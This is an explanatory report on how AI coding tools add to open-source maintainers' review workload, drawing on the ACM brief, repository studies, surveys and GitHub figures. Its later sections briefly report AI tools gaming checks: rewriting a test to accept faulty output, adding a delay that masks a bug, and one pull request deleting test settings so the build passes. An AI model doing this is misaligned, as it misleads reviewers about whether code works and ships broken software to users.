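# AI coding tools and the workload of open-source maintainers

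## What did the ACM authors warn of, and what does a maintainer do?

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code. Phones, cars, cloud services and AI systems all contain it. Each project has at least one maintainer, a person trusted to decide what enters the official code and to keep it working. Anyone else can become a contributor by submitting code, a bug report or other work. Since the early 2020s, both groups have had AI coding tools, which use language models to write or change code. The simplest tools complete a line of code as the programmer types. More recent ones, called agents, take a task described in plain words and work on it on their own.

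In September 2026, six authors, including the computer-security researchers Simson Garfinkel and Josiah Dykstra, warned that AI coding tools are making open-source software harder to maintain and secure. They wrote for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society. ACM announced their paper on 15 September in a news release, which Targeted News Service carried under the headline "AI Is Reshaping Open Source Software and Straining the Systems That Sustain It". The paper is one of the council's TechBriefs, which ACM describes on its *TechBriefs* page as short technical bulletins meant mainly to inform and secondarily to advocate particular policies.

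Two days after the announcement, Zorz (2026) summarised the paper in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, an article for the security news site Help Net Security. The claims that follow are the ACM authors', as he reported them.

### The claims and what they rest on

The authors begin by describing how much depends on open source. They cite a Harvard Business School paper which estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Software, Public Policy, and the Stakes of Getting It Right* dates the estimate to 2024 and adds a companion estimate that open source is worth about $8.8 trillion to its users. These figures measure what the world would lose if the projects decayed, but they don't show whether AI is making them decay.

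Most open-source projects accept code from outside contributors, and a vetted group of maintainers decides what goes in. The ACM authors first warn that AI has made code easy to write and submit, and that some of what arrives is poor. Contributors mainly submit issues, which are public reports of bugs or requests for changes, and pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept or reject. Both used to take real effort, and Wiles (2026) argues in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that this effort worked as a filter. To offer a fix, a person had to reproduce the bug, find the right place in unfamiliar code and write something that worked, and people with only a passing interest gave up on the way. Now a contributor can give an agent the text of an issue and submit the result without reading it.

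Wiles says AI coding tools have taken most of the annoyance out of his own work, and he thinks the people who overwhelm maintainers are mostly trying to help. But he also describes popular projects as drowning in "slop". AI slop usually means low-quality AI-generated submissions, though researchers who try to count it use different definitions. The ACM authors know the field and have observed that some of the new material is poor, but Zorz reports no count behind their statement.

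The ACM authors allow that quality may improve as models do, but they warn that a human still has to assess the added volume. Zorz's account gives no measurement to support this central argument. In an invented example, a project receives 20 pull requests a month and its maintainers spend half an hour on each, or ten hours in total. If the number triples to 60, they spend 30 hours, even if the quality stays the same. To get back to ten hours, they would have to cut the average to ten minutes. Better code would help because it needs fewer rounds of correction, and AI tools that assist the reviewer might help too. Maintainers could also reject some submissions unread, at the risk of losing good ones. So the claim that AI adds work depends on whether the time per submission falls as fast as the number of submissions rises. The authors' premise that a person must look at each submission implies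 some minimum review time, but doesn't establish how long that is.

The authors think the same AI tools can both help and harm security. As evidence of the help, they cite Google's report that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, including some projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. That count stops eleven months before the paper came out, which is a long time in this field. The authors infer the harm. A model that can find and fix a flaw can also help someone write an attack, and because so much of the world runs the same code, one flaw can do damage in many places. They doubt that restricting the strongest security models to trusted users will help, since general-purpose models keep getting stronger. This is a forecast, and a reader could reject it while accepting the rest of the paper. Even a restriction that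 lasts only a few months gives maintainers that time to fix the flaws trusted users find.

Flaws that AI tools find also push organisations to patch sooner, which the authors say is difficult because of how open-source dependencies fit together. A dependency is software that other software needs in order to work. Suppose an online shop uses a payment library, the payment library uses a second library for encrypted connections, and someone finds a flaw in the second library. Its maintainers have to write and release a fix. The maintainers of the payment library then have to adopt the new version, test it and make their own release before the shop can update. A delay at any step holds up everyone after it. Some packaging systems let the shop fetch the repaired library directly if the versions are compatible. When the shop does have to wait for each release, finding flaws faster does little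 for it by itself, but gives maintainers more reports to answer, including those from bug bounties, which pay people for reporting real security flaws.

Figures support the authors' claim that money is unevenly spread. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in more than a hundred times as much as the Apache Software Foundation, which the authors use as their example of projects that rely on volunteer labour and sponsorship. Those figures are the incomes of two umbrella organisations and don't measure what maintainers are paid. The signatories to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* wrote that most maintainers of critical projects get little or no sustained support.

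Finally, the ACM authors concede that ecosystem-wide numbers on AI's effects are hard to collect, because every project governs itself. No central body records how long reviews take or how many submissions maintainers close. Researchers at Tilburg University describe a similar gap on their project page, *Understanding the Negative Impact of AI on Open Source Software Development Communities*. They write that research has concentrated on productivity gains from tools such as GitHub Copilot and has paid little attention to new burdens on maintainers. They plan to combine data from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, with surveys and interviews. The lack of ecosystem-wide figures somewhat weakens the ACM authors' claim about added review work, which has to rest on studies of particular projects and on what maintainers report.

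The authors also urge projects to invest more in fundraising, packaging, documentation and establishing what the software should do. They argue that people still have to work out what a project needs and get its community to agree. They also want institutions to learn more about the software they run, and note that few open-source applications come with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of an application's components.

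### One bug fix, from pull request to release

The argument about volume depends on what review involves, which a very small repair can illustrate. Websites might use a library written in the programming language Python to split long lists into pages. One of its functions calculates how many pages a list needs by dividing the number of items by the number per page, dropping the remainder and adding one. For 45 items at 20 per page, it correctly returns 3. For 40 items it also returns 3, so visitors find an empty third page. A user notices and opens an issue.

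A second user decides to fix it. She copies the project's code, changes one line and opens a pull request. The maintainer sees her short description and a "diff", which shows the lines she removed and added. Her new line adds 19, one less than the page size, to the number of items before dividing by 20. For 40 items, that gives 59 divided by 20, which is 2 with the remainder dropped. For 45 items, it gives 64 divided by 20, which is still 3.

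The project's automated tests come next. These small programs call the library with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, often on several operating systems and Python versions. By default, GitHub requires a maintainer to approve the test run for a first-time contributor, because the tests run a stranger's code on machines that someone else pays for. A few minutes later, a green tick appears beside the pull request to show that the tests passed.

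A maintainer first triages submissions, quickly sorting out which ones deserve full attention. This means checking whether the bug is real, whether someone else has already fixed it, and whether the change has anything to do with its description. If a submission passes, the maintainer begins the review, examining the change before deciding whether to accept or reject it.

The green tick means that the existing tests still pass, but none of them covers an empty list. The old line returned 1 page for zero items. The new line adds 19 to zero, divides by 20, drops the remainder and returns 0. Many websites that use the library open page 1 when a visitor arrives, and if the list has zero pages, some of them would now show an error message instead of a blank page. A maintainer who knows how people use the library will think of this, but a newcomer is unlikely to, because nothing in the issue or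 the tests points to it.

The maintainer therefore requests a change in a comment beside the line, asking for a minimum of one page. The contributor revises her code, the tests run again, and the maintainer reads the new version. A single round can take days because both people are fitting it in around other things. When the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the pull request, accepting it into the official code.

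Most users still have the bug, because they install releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes from time to time. To make a release, the maintainer gathers the changes merged since the last one, lists them and raises the version number, say from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. By a common convention, a change in the last digit means that the release contains repairs and should break nothing. He then uploads the release to a public registry, where other people's programs fetch it. If many websites still run the older 1.x series, he may have to repair the same bug there too, in code that looks different.

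### What a reviewer checks

A machine can test whether code runs, but most of a reviewer's other checks require knowledge of the project and its users.

Design is one of them. The contributor could have left the faulty function alone and added an option called `exact` that gives the right page count when switched on. The tests would pass, and the user who reported the bug would be satisfied. But a reviewer would reject that version because the library would then have two ways of counting pages, one of them wrong, and every later user would have to work out which to use.

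The reviewer also examines the tests that come with the change. A bug fix should include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. If the contributor tests her fix with 45 items, the test doesn't show that the fix works, because both versions return 3 and pass. A test with 40 items distinguishes the two versions. Both tests look reasonable, so the reviewer has to do the arithmetic to tell which one checks the fix.

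The maintainer also has to check for security problems. Suppose the pull request also lets visitors set the page size through the web address. This is convenient, but anyone could then request ten million items on a single page and stall the server. Or suppose the contributor saves herself some work by adding a new dependency. The people who control that package, or anyone who steals their password, could then put code into every website that uses the library. Zorz notes that a growing number of attackers plant malicious packages and code in popular repositories. A careful reviewer has to consider that any stranger submitting a change may be hostile, even after reviewing 94 harmless changes.

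Finally, maintainers check whether they will understand the code well enough to repair it in three years. They may have no one to ask, because the code may come from a one-time contributor, someone who submits exactly one pull request or issue to a given project and does not return.

Some maintainers also value review for the people it brings in. The comment about the empty list teaches the contributor something about the library, her next pull request will probably need less correction, and after enough of them the project may make her a maintainer. In the introduction to Open Source Initiative's *maintaine.rs 2025 edition* (2025), a collection of maintainers' stories, Nick Vidal lists mentoring new contributors and handling community dynamics alongside writing code, reviewing issues and merging pull requests. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, describes a session at EuroPython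 2026, a conference for Python programmers, where fifteen maintainers discussed the effects of AI tools on open source for over two hours and kept returning to the loss of human connection. Fifteen people who chose to attend such a session are a small and probably worried sample, but the loss they describe would not show up in a count of hours. A maintainer who spends half an hour correcting a newcomer does so partly to help her become a more capable contributor, and that may not happen if she only pastes the comment into an agent and pastes back the reply.

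### Why a merged change means years of work

Once the maintainer merges the page-counting fix, he is responsible for it, and the contributor owes the project nothing further. If the new line causes trouble, users report it to the maintainer, and the trouble may be something no reviewer could foresee. For example, a programmer might have met the original bug two years earlier and worked around it by making her website subtract one page whenever the items divided evenly. After the update, her website subtracts one from the correct count of 2 pages for 40 items and hides the last 20 items. To her, release 2.4.2 broke the website. Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. When a program has enough users, somebody will rely on each thing it does, including its mistakes.

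Code can also break even when nobody edits it, because the things around it change. In Python 2, `45 / 20` gave 2, with the remainder dropped, but in Python 3 it gives 2.25. A page-counting function that relied on the old behaviour was correct for years, then began to report fractions of a page under Python 3. Python maintainers had to look for lines like that one by one. Dependencies, operating systems, web browsers and security standards also change.

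A new feature takes more work to maintain than a one-line fix. It needs documentation, it attracts questions and requests for extensions, and each later change to the library has to work with it. It is also hard to remove once people use it. Maintainers who decline a working feature are often weighing the contributor's few hours of work, or few minutes with an agent, against an indefinite commitment to maintain it. Often very few people are available to do that maintenance. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, covered a report that found nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two maintainers with low pay.

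AI tools can lighten this side of the work. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) writes about his 15-year-old plugin for the publishing platform WordPress. He made only seven commits (saved sets of changes) to it in 2023, because, he explains, maintaining a project stops being fun when catching up is more of a burden than ignoring it. AI agents have since taken over the chores, after four failed attempts that taught him how to work with them, and he says review now takes him minutes instead of evenings. He still reads every change and makes the decisions himself, which fits the ACM authors' premise that a person must judge the output, but his experience suggests that the judging can be quick. However, he chose the tasks, knew the plugin, and could stop the agents whenever he had read enough for one day, advantages that a maintainer lacks when opening a pull request from a stranger's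 agent.

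## Are open-source projects receiving more submissions, and accepting fewer?

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), published two months before the ACM paper, counts the pull requests and issues that 294 popular projects received from January 2023 to December 2025. The title compares AI slop to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it cannot answer its real users.

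The researchers first read complaints in 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit discussions and 13 email threads among people who mentor newcomers to open source, and drew four predictions for 2025 from them. Projects would receive more pull requests and merge a smaller share of them, and they would receive more issues and complete a smaller share of those. The researchers acknowledge that people who complain in public may not be typical, so the predictions have to be tested against counts of actual pull requests and issues.

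### Projecting a year without the AI surge

Afroz and colleagues chose projects from Good First Issue, an online directory of beginner-friendly tasks. They kept projects with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and at least 100 contributions a year. They dropped any that had been inactive for more than six months or had issues or pull requests switched off. The remaining projects include Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and Grafana, which charts the performance of computer systems. In total, the 294 projects selected had received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 356,972 contributors.

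This selection could bias the results in either direction. Projects that advertise easy tasks probably attract more beginners with AI tools than most projects. But projects so overwhelmed that they switched off pull requests would be missing from the sample.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each measure in 2025 with a projection from its own past. A comparison with similar projects that AI had not reached would have been better, but they had no such group. Comparing 2025 directly with 2024 would have mixed the effect of AI with everything else that was changing. For pull requests, they fitted a statistical model, called a Bayesian structural time series, to the weekly totals for 2023 and 2024 to estimate the usual level and how much it moved from week to week. They then used the model to simulate many versions of 2025 in which the old pattern continued. The average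 of those versions is the projection, and the gap between it and the actual 2025 totals is the estimated effect.

Suppose a group of projects received about 100 pull requests a week for two years, with most weeks between 90 and 110. A single week of 107 in 2025 would be within the normal range, but an average of 107 over a whole year would be hard to explain by chance, because the high and low weeks should mostly cancel out. Afroz and colleagues counted a difference as significant if the model gave at least a 95% probability that it was more than chance.

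### More pull requests, and more of them merged

In 2025 the projects received 6.80% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week. That percentage implies a projection of about 7,600 a week and an actual number of about 8,200. The average project received 28 a week instead of the projected 26, an excess of just under two a week, or about 92 over the year. If each took half an hour to review, as in the earlier invented example, reviewing them would take the project's maintainers an extra 53 minutes a week.

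Pull requests to some projects increased much more than the average suggests. Kibana, a data exploration tool made by the company Elastic, received 303 a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Another 20% increase, like the one in 2024, would have brought the 2025 figure to about 437. The remaining 108 a week equal about a fifth of the excess for the whole sample. Because one project accounts for so much of the excess, the typical project probably received even fewer than two extra pull requests a week.

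The table compares 2025 with the projection, both for all contributors and separately for recurring contributors, who had submitted more than once to a project, and one-time contributors. The last column combines the two before it. If projects receive 6.80% more pull requests and merge a 1.06% smaller share of them, they merge about 5.7% more pull requests in total.

| Contributors | Extra pull requests a week | Share merged | Number merged (calculated) |
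|---|---|---|---|
| All | +520 (+6.80%) | −1.06% | about +5.7% |
| Recurring | +497 (+6.91%) | −3.45% | about +3.2% |
| One-time | +25 (+5.84%) | −18.18% | about −13.4% |

The rows are slightly inconsistent. The share merged fell by less overall than in either group, although the groups kept almost the same relative sizes. This is probably because Afroz and colleagues projected each row separately, and each projection has its own error. Adding the two groups together gives an increase of about 3% in merged pull requests, compared with 5.7% in the top row. By either calculation, the projects accepted more pull requests in 2025 than projected from their history, even though they turned down a larger share of submissions.

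Only one-time contributors had fewer pull requests accepted. Projects merged about four in ten of their pull requests, compared with a projection of about half. That drop is almost three times the measure's normal variation before 2025. But one-time contributors sent only about 5% of all pull requests. Across the whole sample, they sent 25 extra a week, or one more per project every twelve weeks. Because projects merged a smaller share, about 50 more of these pull requests failed each week, or one per project every five or six weeks.

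### Strangers or regulars?

Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to strangers. Many of these contributors are well known to the projects, since maintainers and employees of companies like Elastic open pull requests in their own projects. If an AI tool helps a maintainer finish two fixes in an afternoon instead of one, the count rises just as it does when a stranger sends an unwanted change.

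But "recurring" contributors also include anyone who points an agent at a project's list of easy issues and submits five pull requests in one evening. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who complained that contributors were "gobbling up" issues, especially the simplest ones. The merge figures suggest that such people were a minority. The published numbers are rounded, but they imply that projects merged at least 70% of recurring contributors' pull requests in 2025, which would be unlikely if most of those contributors were spammers. The share merged fell by 3.45%, however, so some of them may have been.

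The one-time group has a different problem, because rejection affects who is in it. Newcomers may give up after a failed pull request and remain one-time contributors, while those who succeed may send another and become recurring contributors. If AI tools make that next pull request so easy that more of the successful newcomers return, the one-time group's merge ratio would fall even if nobody's code got worse. Afroz and colleagues don't separate this effect from a real decline in quality, so the 18.18% drop may overstate how much worse newcomers' submissions became.

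Maintainers' behaviour may have changed as well. A maintainer who has grown suspicious of polished work from strangers might close a pull request that she would have helped improve in 2023. Afroz and colleagues take the lower merge ratio as evidence of lower quality. Lower quality probably explains some of the drop, but the ratio also depends on the reviewer's patience and the project's rules.

### What the repository counts leave open

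Afroz and colleagues chose 2025 as the dividing line because complaints clustered in that year and AI tools had become routine. They did not observe who used AI, so their estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. More than 36 million new developers joined GitHub in a year, and merged pull requests rose 23% to an average of 43.2 million a month, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025). Some of that growth comes from AI, but some would have happened anyway.

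Other features of the method could make the estimate too low. People already used AI coding tools in 2023 and 2024, so the projection includes part of the tools' effect. The researchers also removed accounts with a bot marker in their names, because they wanted to study human participation. This excludes older automation, such as programs that propose dependency updates, but it also excludes AI agents that open pull requests under their own marked accounts, which are the clearest cases of AI-made submissions. Agents that work through a person's account are still counted.

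The researchers tested the model by rerunning the analysis as if the surge had begun a year early, in January 2024. Because there was no surge then, the result should have been close to zero. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which makes it less likely that the 6.80% increase is only ordinary growth. However, they ran this placebo test only on the overall totals, not on the separate groups of contributors, so it did not check the 18.18% drop, the paper's most striking result.

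The measures for issues failed the same test, because the model showed significant changes in 2024, before the supposed cause. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, projects received 8.12% fewer issues than projected in 2025, or about 431 fewer a week. They also completed a 3.40% smaller share of them. The number of issues fell early in the year and rose sharply near the end, when the share completed was dropping fastest. Afroz and colleagues suggest this happened because tools for writing code matured first and agents able to search code for bugs came later. That may be right, but issue numbers were already shifting before 2025, so the 8.12% drop is poor evidence that AI reduced the number of reports, and the late rise is only weak evidence that AI has begun to increase it.

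### What maintainers report

Those counts stop in December 2025. In spring 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, asked contributors and maintainers about their experience. Its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* took 15 to 20 minutes, and people who finished it received a discount on the foundation's training courses and exams. Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software, sponsored the work, and the foundation published the results on 20 October.

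The survey had 234 respondents. The organisers recruited them through the foundation's newsletters and social media, and through partners including Red Hat (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). This probably misses many hobby projects with no connection to the foundation. It may also attract people with strong feelings about AI, who have more reason to spend 20 minutes answering questions about it.

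In a survey described in the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers reported more contributions since the rise of generative AI, as did 69% of those on projects with more than 50 contributors. These results agree with Afroz and colleagues' finding that submissions are rising for many projects. They don't show how large the rise is, because a maintainer could truthfully report an increase whether their project went from 26 pull requests a week to 28 or to 100.

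Maintainers of large projects also report more strain. According to Rudra, 64% of them say reviews now take longer, 63% worry about burnout, and 60% worry about the quality of contributions. Carter, who heads research at the Linux Foundation, writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that burnout has displaced code quality as the main concern on these projects. That ranking is fragile, because the three-point gap would be only seven people even if all 234 respondents had maintained large projects.

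The same survey contains a possible explanation for the extra pull requests from regular contributors. Respondents estimated that AI cuts the time they spend writing code by 52% on average, though 21% said it made complex tasks take longer. These figures are less precise than they look, because people usually don't know exactly how long a task would have taken without AI. Still, if regular contributors write code anywhere near twice as fast, some of them will submit more of it.

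### How much of it is slop?

The survey's best-known figure is that about 25% of incoming pull requests are AI slop, rising to 31% on large projects. As Rudra points out, the figure is an average of estimates from 111 respondents. Nobody checked a sample of pull requests. Maintainers may remember bad submissions better than good ones, which could inflate their estimates.

Published accounts also describe the category differently. The Linux Foundation's announcement calls the pull requests "low-quality", also known as AI slop. Carter describes them as low-quality, AI-generated submissions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes them as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include excellent code written by an AI tool.

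These definitions can give very different answers for the same project. Suppose AI tools wrote 40 of 100 pull requests and people wrote the other 60, and 10 in each group are poor. Then 20% are low-quality, 10% are both low-quality and AI-generated, and 50% are at least one of the two, because that count includes all 40 from AI tools and the 10 poor ones from people. The foundation's two descriptions both require poor quality, so Zorz's "or" is probably a loose paraphrase. The descriptions still leave some doubt about whether respondents counted poor work that people wrote by hand.

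That doubt makes it unclear how much of the 25% is new. GitHub notes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that maintainers have always dealt with poor submissions, but warns that the number can now grow faster than maintainers can review them. The 25% describes maintainers' impression of their queues, and the 2026 survey has no earlier figure that would show how much AI added. A similar survey in 2021 might have found 20%, which would mean AI had changed little, or 5%, which would mean it had changed a great deal.

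### A much steeper rise across GitHub

The figures in GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, are far larger than anything in the 2025 data. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is about 108 million a month, two and a half times the average in the previous year's report. In September, AI agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. The share of pull requests drafted this way rose from 17% to more than 40% in those six months.

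By these numbers, pull requests that no agent started also grew. If agents started about 18 million pull requests in March and these were 17% of the total, the total was about 108 million, and roughly 90 million were started without an agent. In September the total was at most 275 million, which leaves up to 165 million started without an agent. Some of those surely contain AI-written code too, since a person can copy code from a chatbot and open the pull request herself. So the number of agent-started pull requests is probably lower than the number in which AI wrote much of the code.

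Monthly commits on GitHub have risen just as steeply. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that they grew sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, and that GitHub needed 4 million more processor cores to handle the load. GitHub has a commercial interest in reporting this growth because it sells Copilot, its own AI coding tool. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports the 40% figure alongside the launch of a new Copilot product. But GitHub is unlikely to have invented a need for 4 million processor cores, and activity on the site is clearly rising.

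It is much less clear how much of this reaches open-source maintainers, because GitHub hosts companies' private code as well as open-source projects. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes a developer who types a short instruction and walks away, and minutes later a finished change is waiting for review. That change creates no work for an open-source volunteer if the developer works at a bank and a colleague reviews it for the bank's private software, or if she is working alone on her own project and merges it herself.

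GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) gives a narrower figure that is closer to open source. It covers activity that developers in one economy send to public repositories (the online folders that hold projects' code) in another. This activity rose by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which is fast for three months, and it did so before most of the rise in agent-started pull requests. However, the figure combines pull requests with pushes, which are uploads of commits by people who already have permission to make them. A team spread across three countries could therefore raise the figure without any submissions from outsiders.

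### Why the measures disagree

Timing explains part of the gap. Afroz and colleagues' data end three months before GitHub put agents' share at 17%, and nine months before it put that share above 40%. The 6.80% excess therefore describes an early stage, and the figure for 2026 could be much higher. But it may not have grown as fast as the platform totals. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May 2026, while agents' output on GitHub was still climbing in September.

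The baselines also differ. Afroz and colleagues subtract the level that earlier years would predict, while GitHub's totals include all growth. Survey respondents compare the present with what they remember from before generative AI, which for some means 2022. A project that has grown steadily for three years could therefore show no excess in the repository analysis, even though its maintainer correctly reports in a survey that contributions have risen.

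A small rise in volume can also come with a large rise in bad submissions. Suppose a project received 100 pull requests a month before AI tools spread, 20 of them poor, and now receives 107, 27 of them poor. The total has grown by 7%, close to the excess that Afroz and colleagues found, while the number of poor ones has grown by 35%. A quarter of the submissions are now poor, as in the Linux Foundation survey. If AI-written pull requests also replace some handwritten ones, the mix can change a lot while the total barely changes. The extra work for maintainers then depends less on how many pull requests arrive than on how long it takes to recognise and deal with the bad ones.

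## What makes AI-written submissions costly to review, and who bears the cost?

Before AI coding tools, a competent-looking pull request usually came from someone who had spent hours on it. Wiles pointed out that this effort put many people off submitting. Maintainers could also learn something from the effort of those who did submit, according to *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 209 open-source projects. A stranger who had found the right file, followed the project's conventions and written a test probably understood the problem, so the change was worth reading. Even if the code was weak, the stranger had shown enough interest to be worth teaching.

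An AI tool can now write a pull request's code, tests and description, and the replies to its reviewer, in minutes. A pull request from a programmer who has never run the project can therefore look the same as one from a programmer who knows it well. The maintainer has to check the work to tell them apart, and the time this takes has not fallen as much as the time needed to write a submission. Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's sample that ban AI contributions, 34 cite the burden on maintainers as a reason. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, write that AI has eliminated the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit careless submissions.

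*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the cost of checking as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. A contributor who spends five minutes with an agent and takes up half an hour of a reviewer's time has no reason to consider that half hour. The paper adds that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one. Like the ACM paper's central claim, this assumes that AI does not shorten each review enough to make up for the larger number, so it needs evidence about what reviewers do.

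### Pull requests that maintainers labelled slop

Vanderose and his co-authors at the University of Namur, Hugo Raskin and Xavier Devroey, looked for submissions that maintainers had called slop. Because maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, the researchers searched pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for "slop" and similar terms, such as "ai spam". Raskin read the 1,959 matches and removed 173 false positives, including some from projects where "slop" meant something else. The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from only 76 repositories.

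The earliest dates from July 2024. Contributors opened no more than five a month until late summer 2025, then 13 in September and 50 in October. The number reached 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and stayed close to that in June (327) and July (335), when the data end.

Maintainers merged 11 of these pull requests, or 0.6%. This rate is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code in general, because a maintainer who calls something slop has usually already decided against it. Most of the rejections were probably quick. Half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, including any time the maintainer spent asleep or at another job, and the median pull request received one comment from someone other than its author.

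Maintainers could not have recognized the slop pull requests by their size. The median one had one commit and changed two files, the same medians that Gousios and colleagues found in 2014 for 166,884 pull requests written before AI coding tools existed. Projects merged about 85% of those earlier pull requests. Two thirds of the slop pull requests were linked to an issue, so they at least appeared to address something a user had raised. Only 13.9% of the submitters disclosed from the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

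The count is a lower bound on what maintainers regard as slop, since many will have closed such submissions without comment or used another word. Some of the increase may come from wider use of the word "slop," which became far more common in 2025. Maintainers applied the label by judgment, so they may have applied it to clumsy work that a beginner wrote by hand. Only 4.1% of submitters protested, which suggests that such mistakes were not very common, though a discouraged beginner might leave without protesting.

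Two projects account for about 42% of the cases. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five cases in two years. Even if every slop pull request in July 2026 had taken maintainers half an hour, the total would have been about 168 hours, an average of a little over two hours for each of the 76 projects. So for most projects, the submissions that maintainers openly call slop are a small part of the workload.

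### What was wrong with them

The researchers also recorded the reasons maintainers gave. The table lists the eleven most common, excluding silence and closures by bots. One pull request can have several reasons.

| Reason | Pull requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | Used AI in click, which did not allow it |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | Removed uptime-kuma's automated test settings so that the build would pass |
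| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | Closed on that impression in pandas |
| Pointless change | 92 | Edited code that vLLM had already marked as obsolete |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | Ignored the project's form for pull requests |
| Author's profile | 82 | New account that opened several pull requests in a short time |
| Duplicate | 76 | Repeated the changes in another open pull request |
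| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | Left out a screenshot that the project required |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | Relied on a wrong assumption about the bug in freqtrade |
| Inconsistent changes | 49 | Code did not match its description in pandas |
| Speculative change | 46 | Fixed a fault in transformers that could not occur in practice |

Maintainers gave no reason for closing 439 (about a quarter) of the 1,779 pull requests that the researchers could still read, and 339 of those 439 were in the transformers and click projects. The researchers write that most closures came without a reason, which contradicts these counts from their own table. They suspect fatigue, although some maintainers may also have decided that answering careless submissions invites more of them.

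Some of these reasons take much more work to discover than others. A maintainer can see at a glance that a contributor has ignored the form or left out the screenshot. Finding out that a fix is incorrect means working out what causes the bug, which is most of the work of fixing it. The speculative change in transformers came from a false alarm in a program that scans code for errors. To reject it, someone had to establish that the fault never happens, which can take longer than reviewing a real fix. The submissions that take the most work to review are those with no problems visible at first glance, and many of them never get a slop label.

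### Checking code that looks finished

Baltes and colleagues give examples of how generated code can appear to fix a bug without fixing it. Suppose a web page sometimes fails because it tries to show a list before the list has arrived. An AI tool may add a short delay, after which the list has usually arrived. The tests pass and the page works on the contributor's laptop, but it still fails for users with slow connections. AI tools also sometimes rewrite a test to accept the faulty behaviour. In the page-counting library, that would mean changing the test for 40 items so that it expects 3 pages. The test would then pass, and the reviewer would have to notice that the contributor had changed the test instead of fixing the code.

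*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) draws on 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, found by searching for "ai slop" in September 2025. The researchers used an AI tool to sort the posts into themes, then one of them checked every label and changed 234. A member of one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour each, that would take two and a half hours of every reviewer's day. Another programmer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others complained that contributors paste the reviewer's comments back into the AI tool as the next prompt, which leaves the reviewer doing the contributor's job.

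The posts explain how the burden arises but can't show how common it is. People who use the term "AI slop" already have a negative view of it, and the researchers left out one thread because it was about using AI successfully. Many of the posts concern teams inside companies, where colleagues can be told to do better. Five of the seven example comments about reviewers' workload come from one Reddit thread.

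Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* They recruited 239 respondents from 31 countries through projects that had received pull requests from agents, other established open-source projects, and LinkedIn. About half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. They rated each kind twice, once as written by a person and once as written by AI.

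They were less willing to accept the AI version of each of the eight kinds of change. For documentation updates, the share who were likely or very likely to accept fell from 85.4% to 66.9%. The largest drop, from 52.3% to 19.7%, was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. This makes sense because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so a reviewer who accepts a refactoring partly relies on the author having thought about the rest. For code that affects security, the share fell only from 8.4% to 5.4%, because few reviewers would accept such code on trust from anyone.

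These differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. Every respondent rated the human version first, and the question about AI emphasized the need for a human explanation more. The responses also come from a questionnaire, and a tired reviewer with 15 open pull requests may behave differently.

Two hundred respondents gave usable answers about what they had changed in practice. 125 said they now check more thoroughly, for example by running the code on their own machine or reading the tests that came with it, and 119 said they ask for the reasoning behind the change or for a person who will take responsibility for it. Rahman and colleagues call this missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", work that the contributor left undone and the reviewer has to do. One respondent gave the example of a contributor saving ten minutes and a reviewer losing an hour,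 but the survey did not time any reviews.

Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, measured this more directly. They analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. If each round takes as long as before, a 30-minute review would take about 34 minutes. That is a real increase, but far less than an hour for every ten minutes.

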